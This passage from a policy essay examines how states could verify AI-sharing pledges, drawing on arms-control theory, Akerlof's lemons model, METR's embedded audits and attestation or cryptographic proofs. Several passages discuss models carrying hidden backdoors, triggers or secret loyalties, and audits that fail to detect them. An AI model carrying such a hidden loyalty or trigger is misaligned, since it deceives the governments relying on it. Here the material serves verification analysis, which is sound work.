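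American sanctions then weakened the inspections. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and it later added the company's British subsidiary, which included the centre. The inspectors then had trouble obtaining some of their testing tools. When the United States tightened its rules in 2020, British officials feared they could no longer give enough assurance about some new products. In July 2020 the British government announced that Huawei equipment would have to be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027. The reports from these years do not describe anyone finding a Chinese backdoor.

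Some of this would be easier with AI, because checking whether two copies of a model's weights match takes little effort. It would be harder to show that the training records the provider hands over produced the delivered weights, which is the AI equivalent of matching source code to binaries. Repeating the whole training run could cost as much as the original, and small differences between chips could still produce a different file. An engineer could also read Huawei's source code, however untidy it was, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way.

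### When inspection reveals too much

Huawei had to accept inspectors to keep its British customers. A state with a commanding lead in AI needs its partners less than Huawei needed those customers, and it has more to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines the same difficulty in agreements to limit weapons.

They argue that such a deal must meet two requirements, which they call transparency and security. Inspection must be close enough that a cheat would probably be caught, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If any inspection close enough to meet the first requirement would fail the second, no deal is possible, even one that would leave both sides better off.

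The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Suppose a state that cheats in secret has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period, and inspectors have a chance τ of noticing an attempt. The attempt costs k, success would bring a gain of G compared with being caught, and the deal is worth up to S to a state that complies. Leaving out the discount for future gains, inspection deters cheating if

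[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the cheating state's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. With λ at 0.1, S at 100, G at 600 and k at 10, inspectors need at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the cheating. If G rises to 900, they need 78 percent. If the inspected state would refuse any inspection with more than a 60 percent chance of success, because it would expose too many other secrets, a deal is possible when G is 600 but not when it is 900.

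The model assumes that everyone learns of a successful arms build-up. But a provider could train a better AI system and keep it secret, so inspectors would need a 50 percent chance of noticing instead of 44 percent in the first case.

Iraq shows how badly the two requirements can conflict. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

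The severity of the conflict depends partly on which secrets are kept alongside the thing being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place at a few large sites that are hard to disguise, but weapons work is small-scale and quick and could be hidden at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them.

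Counting an AI company's chips is like inspecting the production sites, while checking how the company used those chips is closer to searching the bases. Protecting the weights is manageable, because an inspector can test a model in the provider's laboratory without taking a copy home. Training methods are harder to protect. To confirm that a model is the best one available, an inspector may need to read research plans and compare experiments, and a competitor could learn from these records which ideas work. As Toner pointed out, a valuable method can fit into one sentence, and an inspector who has read it can't give that knowledge back.

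Inspection of American AI laboratories is easier to accept because civilian firms own them and a free press already reports on them, both of which lower the risk in Coe and Vaynman's account. An ally is also less likely than an enemy to exploit what it sees, though the provider may still worry that the ally will leak it.

Inspection can also reveal the recipient's secrets. The Huawei centre normally sent its findings to Huawei and the British authorities at the same time, so that the company could fix the flaws. In 2019 it withheld details of one flaw from Huawei while Britain protected its networks. A recipient that found a suspicious trigger in an AI model would also have to decide whether to tell the provider, because reporting the trigger would show the provider which of the recipient's tests work.

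### Which checks are ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how states might check one another's AI programmes. They imagine an agreement between powers such as the United States and China, in which a well-resourced state tries to cheat. They conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, if governments really wanted to and the inspected countries cooperated. But most of the methods they review would need years of research first.

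| Check | How ready it was | What it could show about a sharing pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Possible at once, given access | How much computing power the provider has declared |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent | Whether staff know of a hidden model or secret instructions |
| Repeating a sample of the work the chips did | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Whether the provider's records are honest |
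| Tamper-resistant devices attached to chips | One design could take under two years to develop and test | What the chips were running |
| Confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions expected soon, but perhaps not secure against a determined state | Whether the recipient gets the model that inspectors examined |

Greater access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk into a data centre and count chips don't need chips that report their own location. This is only partly good news for a sharing pledge, because the provider will be more reluctant to give access than anything else.

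Inspectors could check for a hidden training run by accounting for chip time. The provider declares what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and both sides work out whether the unconfirmed time would be enough to train a forbidden model. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, which supply 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and training a better model would take 20 million. If inspectors can confirm 90 percent of the record, 7.2 million chip-hours remain unconfirmed each month, which is too little to train the model in one month but enough in three. To rule out a hidden run over a whole year, inspectors would have to confirm nearly 98 percent.

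This bookkeeping was designed to enforce a limit on training. A sharing pledge normally lets the provider train whatever it likes, so inspectors would have to trace every large run to a model that the partner has received or knows about. They could also miss a better model that needed little new training, since a company might train the shared model slightly further or find a method that needs far fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms among the main difficulties for verification, along with training spread over many sites, which could combine clusters as small as 5,000 chips.

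A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, shows how extensive inspections might have to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would track supply chains and electricity use to look for undeclared ones. The proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

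The United States and China might accept such intrusion from each other if both feared a catastrophe. A leading state has much less reason to accept it from a partner that only wants to know whether it is getting the best model.

### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest working model for inspecting AI developers comes from the companies' own safety assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compared the researchers to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

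The company can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

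The first results from Anthropic show how much redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

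This is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe, because the evidence that best supported METR's conclusions was also the most useful to a competitor. METR partly addressed the problem by telling readers how much evidence was missing and listing which important parts of it METR could and couldn't discuss. With similar disclosures, a partner government would at least know which conclusions it could check and which it had to take on trust.

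METR had deep access and worked under Anthropic's redaction rules, but it still publicly questioned part of the company's safety case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

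Two months earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The November review is some evidence that these ties do not prevent criticism, but it doesn't change who controls METR's access.

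A foreign government would have further reasons for caution. METR was assessing risk, and its published work does not address whether a foreign ministry gets the same model as an American bank. Someone with METR's access could probably find out, but the foreign government would have to trust an American organisation, subject to American law, about evidence the government could not see.

Britain would still depend on Washington if it sent its own inspectors. Under the June 2026 order, a British inspector working inside Anthropic would have lost access to Fable and Mythos on the same evening as British customers. The dispute over British testing of new models suggests that foreign examiners' access is also subject to political bargaining.

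### Making cheating more expensive

Inspection can be useful even if it proves nothing, because a provider that expects inspectors has to work harder to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find that monitoring never needs to be perfect if it poses no security risk. The inspected state gains from the deal, so a high enough chance of losing those gains will deter it from cheating.

In the first example of a provider's choices, with the chance of discovery at 0.2, full delivery was worth 10 to the provider and hollow delivery 30. Suppose inspection raises that chance to 0.3, which lowers the value of hollow delivery to 20. Suppose it also forces the provider to spend 12 on false records and separate computers, which lowers the value to 8. The provider then does better by delivering in full, even though inspectors would still miss seven out of ten hollow deliveries.

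Keeping false records also means telling more people the secret. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of talking in a given year, a secret shared by 20 people has about a 10 percent chance of getting out that year. With 200 people, the chance is about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why interviews and whistleblower protection may achieve more than their low cost implies.

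A partner may not need proof either. Patell and Guest note that when an adversary is unsure about American intentions, raising its confidence might be enough to keep it from going to war. A government deciding whether to rely on a shared model for its tax office could likewise accept some remaining doubt, especially if it keeps the model away from its most sensitive work.

A clean report should still reduce the partner's doubts only a little. If the partner put the chance of a hollow delivery at 20 percent, and inspectors would catch 30 percent of such deliveries, a clean report would lower the chance to about 15 percent. The provider will want to present the report as proof that the system is sound. Britain's experience in 2016 shows that officials may be reassured before inspectors have seen enough.

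Partial inspection also does little against a provider with a commanding lead. In the earlier example of such a lead, the provider loses 30 by delivering in full and only 50 if hollow delivery is discovered. With the same inspection, hollow delivery is still worth 23. To make cheating worse than refusing the deal, inspectors would need to catch more than three-quarters of hollow deliveries. That would probably require the kind of access that a dominant provider has most reason to refuse.

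## What happens to a sharing deal when the recipient cannot check?

Tests and inspections can reduce a partner's doubts about a shared AI system but rarely end them. The remaining doubts affect the deal before the provider delivers anything, because the partner must decide how much to give up for a system it can't fully judge. If it doubts too much, it will turn down even an honest offer.

### The market for lemons

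The economist George Akerlof described this problem in a 1970 paper about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons (American slang for bad cars), and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers value a good car at $10,000 and a lemon at $4,000, so they will pay at most the average, $7,000, for a car they can't judge. Owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only lemons remain and pay at most $4,000. Good cars no longer sell, although each sale would have left the buyer and seller a combined $2,000 better off.

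Trade can disappear when quality varies by degrees. In Akerlof's example, a car is worth anything from 0 to 2 to its owner, with every value equally likely. It is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price p, only owners who value their car below p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth at most p/2 to its owner and ¾p to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so nobody buys.

A state offered shared AI is dealing with a single seller, so it has to average over what that provider might deliver, much as a car buyer averages over the cars on a lot. In return, it may be giving up something more valuable than money, such as its own AI programme.

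### The recipient's decision

Suppose genuine sharing is worth 100 to a recipient, hollow sharing is worth 20, and the recipient would lose 60 by closing its own programme. If it believes with probability b that the provider is genuine, the delivery is worth 100b + 20(1 − b) to it on average. This offsets the loss of 60 only if b is at least 50 percent.

If the recipient is initially 40 percent confident that the provider is genuine, the delivery is worth 52 and the recipient should refuse. A test might change that decision. Suppose the test wrongly fails 5 percent of genuine providers and catches 30 percent of hollow deliveries. In 1,000 such cases, 380 of the 400 genuine providers would pass, and so would 420 of the 600 hollow ones. Of the 800 that pass, 380 are genuine, or 47.5 percent. This raises the value of the delivery to 58, but the recipient should still refuse.

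If the test catches 60 percent of hollow deliveries, only 240 of them pass, along with 380 genuine ones. After a pass, the recipient puts the chance that the delivery is genuine at 380 out of 620, or about 61 percent, and the deal succeeds.

| Share of hollow deliveries caught | Belief after a pass | Most the recipient would give up | Does it accept a cost of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 40 percent | 52 | No |
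| 30 percent | 47.5 percent | 58 | No |
| 60 percent | 61 percent | 69 | Yes |
| 90 percent | 86 percent | 89 | Yes |

The deal becomes worthwhile once the test catches about 37 percent of altered models. In the experiments described earlier, comparing a service with a genuine copy detected about three-quarters of them, which would be ample, but a partner state often has no genuine copy. Black-box audits of models with a secret loyalty detected none when the auditors didn't know whom the model served, so passing such an audit should leave the recipient's belief unchanged at about 40 percent.

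Even an accurate test is little help if the recipient has to close its programme before the model arrives.

### What an honest provider loses

In this example, an honest provider gets no deal if the recipient's test catches only 30 percent of hollow deliveries, because the recipient then turns everyone away. If the test catches 60 percent, an honest provider gets a deal 95 percent of the time, so it has a strong interest in better tests. The better test also helps some cheats, because a provider that makes a hollow delivery now gets a deal 40 percent of the time instead of never.

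False alarms hurt honest providers directly. One of the identity tests described earlier wrongly flagged an honest service 67 percent of the time when the company had given the model standing instructions. If that test caught 90 percent of hollow deliveries, a pass would raise the recipient's belief that the delivery was genuine to about 69 percent, but an honest provider would still pass only one time in three.

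The two sides could try to save the deal by agreeing on a smaller concession, such as closing only part of the recipient's programme. Without a test, the recipient would give up at most 52. But a provider that really shares its technology loses some of its lead and may want a concession of at least 55, while one planning a hollow delivery would accept 52 or much less. If the honest provider walks away, the recipient should conclude, as in Akerlof's result but with one seller, that anyone still willing to sign is offering the hollow version, which is worth only 20.

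A scandal elsewhere can have a similar effect. If news that another partner received a hollow system lowers the recipient's starting belief from 40 to 25 percent, passing the 60 percent test raises it only to 44 percent, and the deal fails. For the same reason, a provider that keeps inspectors out to protect its training methods may have to accept smaller concessions or lose deals altogether, even when its security concerns are genuine.

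### When a recipient signs anyway

If the recipient values genuine sharing at G, hollow sharing at H and the concession it makes in return at C, accepting the deal is worthwhile only if it thinks the probability that the sharing is genuine is at least (C − H)/(G − H). Changing just one of the values in the example gives a very different result.

| Situation | Belief needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 50 percent |
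| The concession costs 30 instead of 60 | 12.5 percent |
| The concession costs 15 | None |
| The hollow version is worth 50 instead of 20 | 20 percent |
| The hollow version does harm and is worth −20 | 67 percent |

A weak model can be better than none. A recipient that gives up only 15 is better off even if it is certain that the delivery will be hollow. This fits the history of arms sales, where many buyers knowingly accepted export versions of tanks and aircraft. Covert control is different because it can leave the recipient worse off than having no system, in which case passing the 60 percent test would no longer be enough.

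Repeated dealings could also keep a provider honest. A car buyer may never meet the seller again, but governments deal with each other for decades and can refuse the next agreement if the last one disappointed them. This works only if the recipient eventually notices the problem and still has something to withhold. A government can stop an annual payment at once, but it can't easily reopen an AI programme after the engineers have left. As the provider's own calculation showed, a partner's anger also matters less to the provider as its lead grows.

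The lemons argument also assumes that the seller knows the quality of what it sells. A minister may sincerely promise a clean model without knowing what an intelligence agency or a company's engineers have done to it, so the minister's sincerity is weak evidence that the model is clean.

Recipients may also have no good alternative. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". Adopting American or Chinese systems exposes a state to data theft, withheld capabilities and cut-offs, while avoiding them may leave it behind economically and militarily. If the leader's progress reduces the value of the recipient's own programme from 60 to 30, the recipient should sign even if it thinks there is an 87 percent chance that the delivery will be hollow. Akerlof's buyers can keep their money, but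 a state with no comparable option may accept a deal it expects to be bad, so its signature is poor evidence that it trusts the provider.

### Sharing older technology on a schedule

Some agreements need less checking because they let the provider keep its best work to itself. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they don't use it to build weapons.

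In the model, a leader and a laggard each decide in every period whether to pay for AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Every discovery has some value, and one will eventually lead to a transformative AI system that gives its owner a decisive advantage, but nobody knows which. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader skips a transfer or the laggard resumes research, cooperation ends permanently.

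The leader gains because it is sure to reach the transformative system first and avoids the accidents the laggard's research might have caused. The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. It also never falls further behind, so its threat to start racing again stays credible.

Paying the laggard to stay out may work less well than sharing technology, because the gap grows until the laggard has no realistic chance of catching up, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start. Stafford and Trager find some cases where payments work and others where only technology sharing does. In a footnote, they mention API access as another way to compensate the laggard without sharing knowledge. API access could fail for the same reason as payments, because the recipient can use the model without learning how to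 build one.

When the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, both sides may accept the deal only if the lead is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. At a gap of two, both sides accept. At three or more, the leader would rather keep everything, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. This is discouraging for partners of a state with a large lead. But if accidents are harmful enough and ordinary discoveries are not too valuable, the leader will keep sharing however far ahead it is, because it wants to stop the laggard from doing dangerous research.

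Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. In this case, the leader hands over one piece of older technology at fixed intervals, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. This can work if the chance and value of each discovery are moderate and any one discovery is unlikely to produce the transformative system. But a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing new to hand over, and the deal then ends because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

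This version removes the need to search a provider's laboratories for a better model, since the deal allows the provider to have one. It doesn't solve hollow delivery, because Stafford and Trager's model assumes that the leader can withhold technology but can't send a fake, and that the laggard always recognises a real transfer. The result therefore applies better to a training method that the recipient's engineers can try for themselves than to a finished model that might contain a backdoor. Stafford and Trager conclude that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary.

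Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967 after states without nuclear weapons, several of which could have built them within a decade, objected to getting nothing in return. The final text promised these states help with peaceful nuclear technology. They could easily tell whether a power station produced electricity, but a recipient of AI may not be able to check what it receives so easily.

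### Hedging after June 2026

Governments that worry about American AI have mostly neither rejected it nor relied on it completely. Some were looking for alternatives before Washington cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models on 12 June. PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reports that in the first week of June the European Commission published a plan to reduce dependence on American technology, and Canada followed with its own. The order therefore can't be the only reason for the shift, though it gave supporters of these plans a vivid example.

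In July, the EU invited bids for seven large computing centres to train AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future at a summit in Montréal on 30 October. The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), lists AI, energy and vaccines among the things a sovereign country now needs "secure access to". Canada joined the European supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to the JUPITER machine in Germany. Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) also promises joint work on cloud services, computing, data and models.

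The most ambitious step came on 2 December, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. It will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as non-profit and puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. Eight large European companies also promised to collaborate on AI projects. President Macron said there was "no other choice for Europeans", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete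 in AI race*.

Reiners writes that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, dismissed Europe's ambitions as backward and counterproductive without addressing the reasons for them.

Waiting can make sense for a government that can't judge an AI system or a great power's promises. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as delaying commitments and cooperating selectively with both the United States and China. An early commitment could tie them to the wrong technology or political bloc, and may be hard to undo. But a recipient's own programme can lose value while the government waits, which weakens its position in later negotiations.

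Chatham House outlines the opposite strategy, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This saves the expense of keeping alternatives, but leaves the country with the most to lose if the guarantee is worthless. Leicht and Ball (2026) propose in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers instead compete on how well they use the best AI in their governments and economies. That could bring large benefits, but it still requires dependable access to someone else's models.

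### The price of a frontier model

A few days after the June order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published an estimate of what independence would cost. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks a group of democracies would need to spend roughly $500 billion over four years to build a model as good as the best American ones.

| Expense | Estimate, in billions of dollars |
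|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting or taking over computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

These items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht says his chip and data-centre figures could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident they are of the right order of magnitude. He thinks the project might produce a frontier model within about two years.

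Leicht's main doubts are political. Governments would have to borrow heavily for a project that might fail. Washington could block sales of Nvidia chips or persuade individual members to leave by offering them better access. To protect its chip supply, the group would have to threaten to withhold things American companies need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. It could not easily use the same leverage to bargain for access to American models. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He concludes that the project will not happen.

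Leicht also argues against a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States keeps selling its best models abroad, importing them is cheaper. If it withholds them, the project can no longer study or distil them, so it falls further behind when it is most needed. This argument overlooks the possibility that a country has access most of the time but needs a fallback for an interruption like the one in June. A model six months behind would serve a tax office well enough for eighteen days. Leicht does accept that such models have uses, and would support them as ordinary economic policy.

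Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about joint development. They think Europe and other partners could probably produce frontier models in the next few years by pooling their computing power, though keeping up afterwards would need much more investment. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's figure differs partly because it covers four years of running a whole company, plus the political payments. But Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with him about whether clever research can make up for fewer chips. Research would have to make up for a large gap, since by their own count the G7 countries without the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

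The new European laboratory is much smaller than either plan. Its initial funding is well under 1 percent of Leicht's estimate, although the public computing power it will use may add considerably to that. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, much of it for AI. It concludes that no group of middle powers can match their spending. However, the blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, warns that Leicht's essay could become a case for doing nothing.

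Leicht would prefer that countries secure access to American models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests that they build data centres for American AI companies in exchange for access on the same terms as American customers. The companies would then have investments to protect and a reason to lobby Washington on their partners' behalf. This might help against a policy that officials debate for months, but it would have done little against an order as sudden as the one in June.

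### Falling back on foreign open weights

A government that can't afford its own frontier model can download one whose weights are public. The strongest of these models are Chinese, and Reiners thinks their appeal to Europeans "may prove irresistible", because they cost much less to run than American models and perform comparably. Meanwhile, Europe is becoming more wary of China, and French and German leaders are pushing for powers to close whole markets to Chinese goods.

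Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones range from a few months to a year. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated a gap of three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. Tran cites a lag of five to twelve months on benchmarks. In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht put the gap at about four months and expected it to grow as American companies restrict their best models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue on the national security site Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, which would make it easier for followers to keep up. Any of these estimates would understate the gap if the leading companies have better models that outsiders can't test.

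A free, open model that is six months old may be better than a hollow delivery that is two generations old. If the open model is worth 30 and the hollow delivery 20, the recipient could use the open model instead. It then needs to be only 43 percent confident that the delivery is genuine, down from 50 percent, so a provider that passes the 30 percent test now gets the deal. However, the recipient might also use the open model to improve its own programme. If it would then lose 70 rather than 60 by closing the programme, it needs to be 57 percent confident, and passing the same test is no longer enough.

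Open weights let a government keep using a model but don't guarantee independence, since a Chinese developer could train in a backdoor or a loyalty just as an American one could. Public release offers some protection because researchers everywhere can examine the same file, and the developer can't secretly give one ministry a different version. But a backdoor's trigger could still be aimed at one country, and even thousands of researchers might never try it.

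Future versions of open models may not be public. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose releasing them if they become dangerous enough. Licences can also limit how open models are used. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that a country combine several import deals for the best models with less capable models under its own control. The overlap costs money, but a government that keeps its own programme and buys from several providers can concede less to each. It then needs less trust in any one of them, as in the example where a concession of 30 required a belief of only 12.5 percent. Each provider also gets less in return, and if a provider wanted the partner to stop developing advanced AI altogether, a deal may no longer be possible.

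## What would make a sharing pledge credible?

A provider that asks a partner for a large concession, such as ending its own AI programme, has to make a promise the partner can believe. Proposals range from tighter contracts to American data centres that allies could shut down remotely. Each would improve a pledge's quality, continuity or independence, but none secures all three on terms that both sides would clearly accept.

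### A pledge precise enough to break

A promise of "access to advanced AI" is very hard to break, because almost any delivery satisfies it. Even a careful plan can have this problem. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for governments to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries that stay outside the project but follow its rules could buy access to models that the project has "chosen to make open-access", so the project could keep its promise by choosing only weak models.

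A better pledge would state which generation of model the provider will share, how long it may delay, how much notice it will give before withdrawing access, and what remedy the recipient has if the provider breaks the pledge. For example, a provider could promise to share each new model within 90 days of first using it outside its own research teams. It could also promise 20 weeks' notice before restricting or withdrawing a model, and agree that the recipient may run a stored copy if the provider fails to give that notice.

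A pledge that defines the generation to be shared by what the provider itself uses does not go out of date, as it would if it named one model. It also covers models that the provider uses but does not sell. The delay determines how far behind the recipient will be. If a new generation appears every six months, a three-month delay leaves the recipient one generation behind half the time, and a one-year delay leaves it two generations behind all the time.

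Notice protects continuity by giving a government time to switch models. In the earlier example, the government's engineers could move two services a week, so 20 weeks' notice would let them move all forty before the cut-off. Notice also leaves time to reverse a hasty decision. The June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and Washington dropped its block on British testing within weeks, as Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. With 20 weeks' notice, neither restriction would have taken effect.

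The provider will reasonably want an exception for emergencies, since a model could turn out to be dangerous. The pledge could limit an emergency suspension to two weeks and require the provider to suspend access for comparable domestic customers too. A provider that used the exception to pressure one partner would then also hurt its own companies.

Some companies already offer binding remedies. Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) reports that the company's contracts with European governments and the European Commission now include its promise to fight any suspension of its European cloud in court. The Stack reports that Microsoft also promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. In a sudden cut-off, the stored code would be more useful than the promise to go to court.

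But a company's promise can't limit its government's powers. For instance, the US government could order Microsoft to stop updating the Swiss copy. A treaty would bind the government, though a later government could break it. Precise wording makes a breach easier to see and harder to excuse, but the partner still needs a way to punish it.

### Proving which model is running

If the pledge names a model, the recipient needs to know that this model is answering its questions. The provider can start by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, a checksum that is practically impossible to reproduce with a different file. A recipient that holds the weights can calculate the fingerprint itself, but a customer of a hosted service can't, because it never sees the file.

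Remote attestation lets a chip report the fingerprint to that customer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the machine's ordinary software can't read or alter.

1. The provider publishes the fingerprints of the agreed weights and of the program that runs them.
2. A server loads the program into the protected area, and the chip calculates the program's fingerprint as it loads.
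3. The program calculates the fingerprint of the weights before using them.
4. The recipient sends the server a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip puts the fingerprints and the random number into a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
6. The recipient checks the signature, confirms that the number is its own, and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

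The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report. The recipient, or someone it trusts, must also examine the program's code to confirm that it measures the weights correctly, which is much easier than examining the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the method to individual answers, with a signed report that ties together the weights, the request, the standing instructions and the answer. If a provider secretly routed a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, those answers would arrive without a valid report.

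Attestation slows a model only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. Model size was a more serious obstacle until recently. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) named the lack of support for several chips working together as the central limitation of Nvidia's H100 generation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a newer system that also encrypts the links between chips.

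The weak point of hardware attestation is that the partner must trust the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on the hardware vendor's attestation system. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a partner receiving AI from the United States would be relying on companies under US authority. If Washington obtained a manufacturer's signing keys, it could produce false reports that pass every check.

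A second worry is that whoever holds the machine could physically attack it. According to the survey, designers have favoured speed over resistance to such attacks. A provider that runs its own data centre could therefore try to tamper with the chips. If the machines were in the recipient's country instead, the provider would fear that the recipient might extract the weights. A site that both governments guard would reassure each of them, but it would be less convenient.

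Attestation prevents the provider from quietly changing the model after calculating its fingerprint. Even perfect attestation can't show that the model is free of backdoors, though, because the provider can plant one beforehand. If many customers check their copies against the same public fingerprint, the provider can't give one ministry a special version, and any flaw found in one copy will be in all of them.

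### Proofs that don't rely on a chip maker

A cryptographic proof can also show which model produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove facts about the weights without revealing them. Along with an answer, it then sends a short proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the request. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less on an ordinary computer.

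Much of a model's work is adding up products of numbers. A method called sumcheck lets the provider prove that a huge sum is correct without the checker redoing it. In each round, the checker sends a random number, and the provider's reply has to fit both that number and its earlier replies. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A provider that started with a wrong total would almost certainly contradict itself.

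Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a thousand times the original calculation or more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported computing requirements from several systems, but these are not directly comparable because the systems use different models and machines.

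| System | Model | Reported proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | About 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve | 124 to 270 million weights | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds |
| Attestable, from a company's blog | 31 billion weights | About 0.02 seconds |

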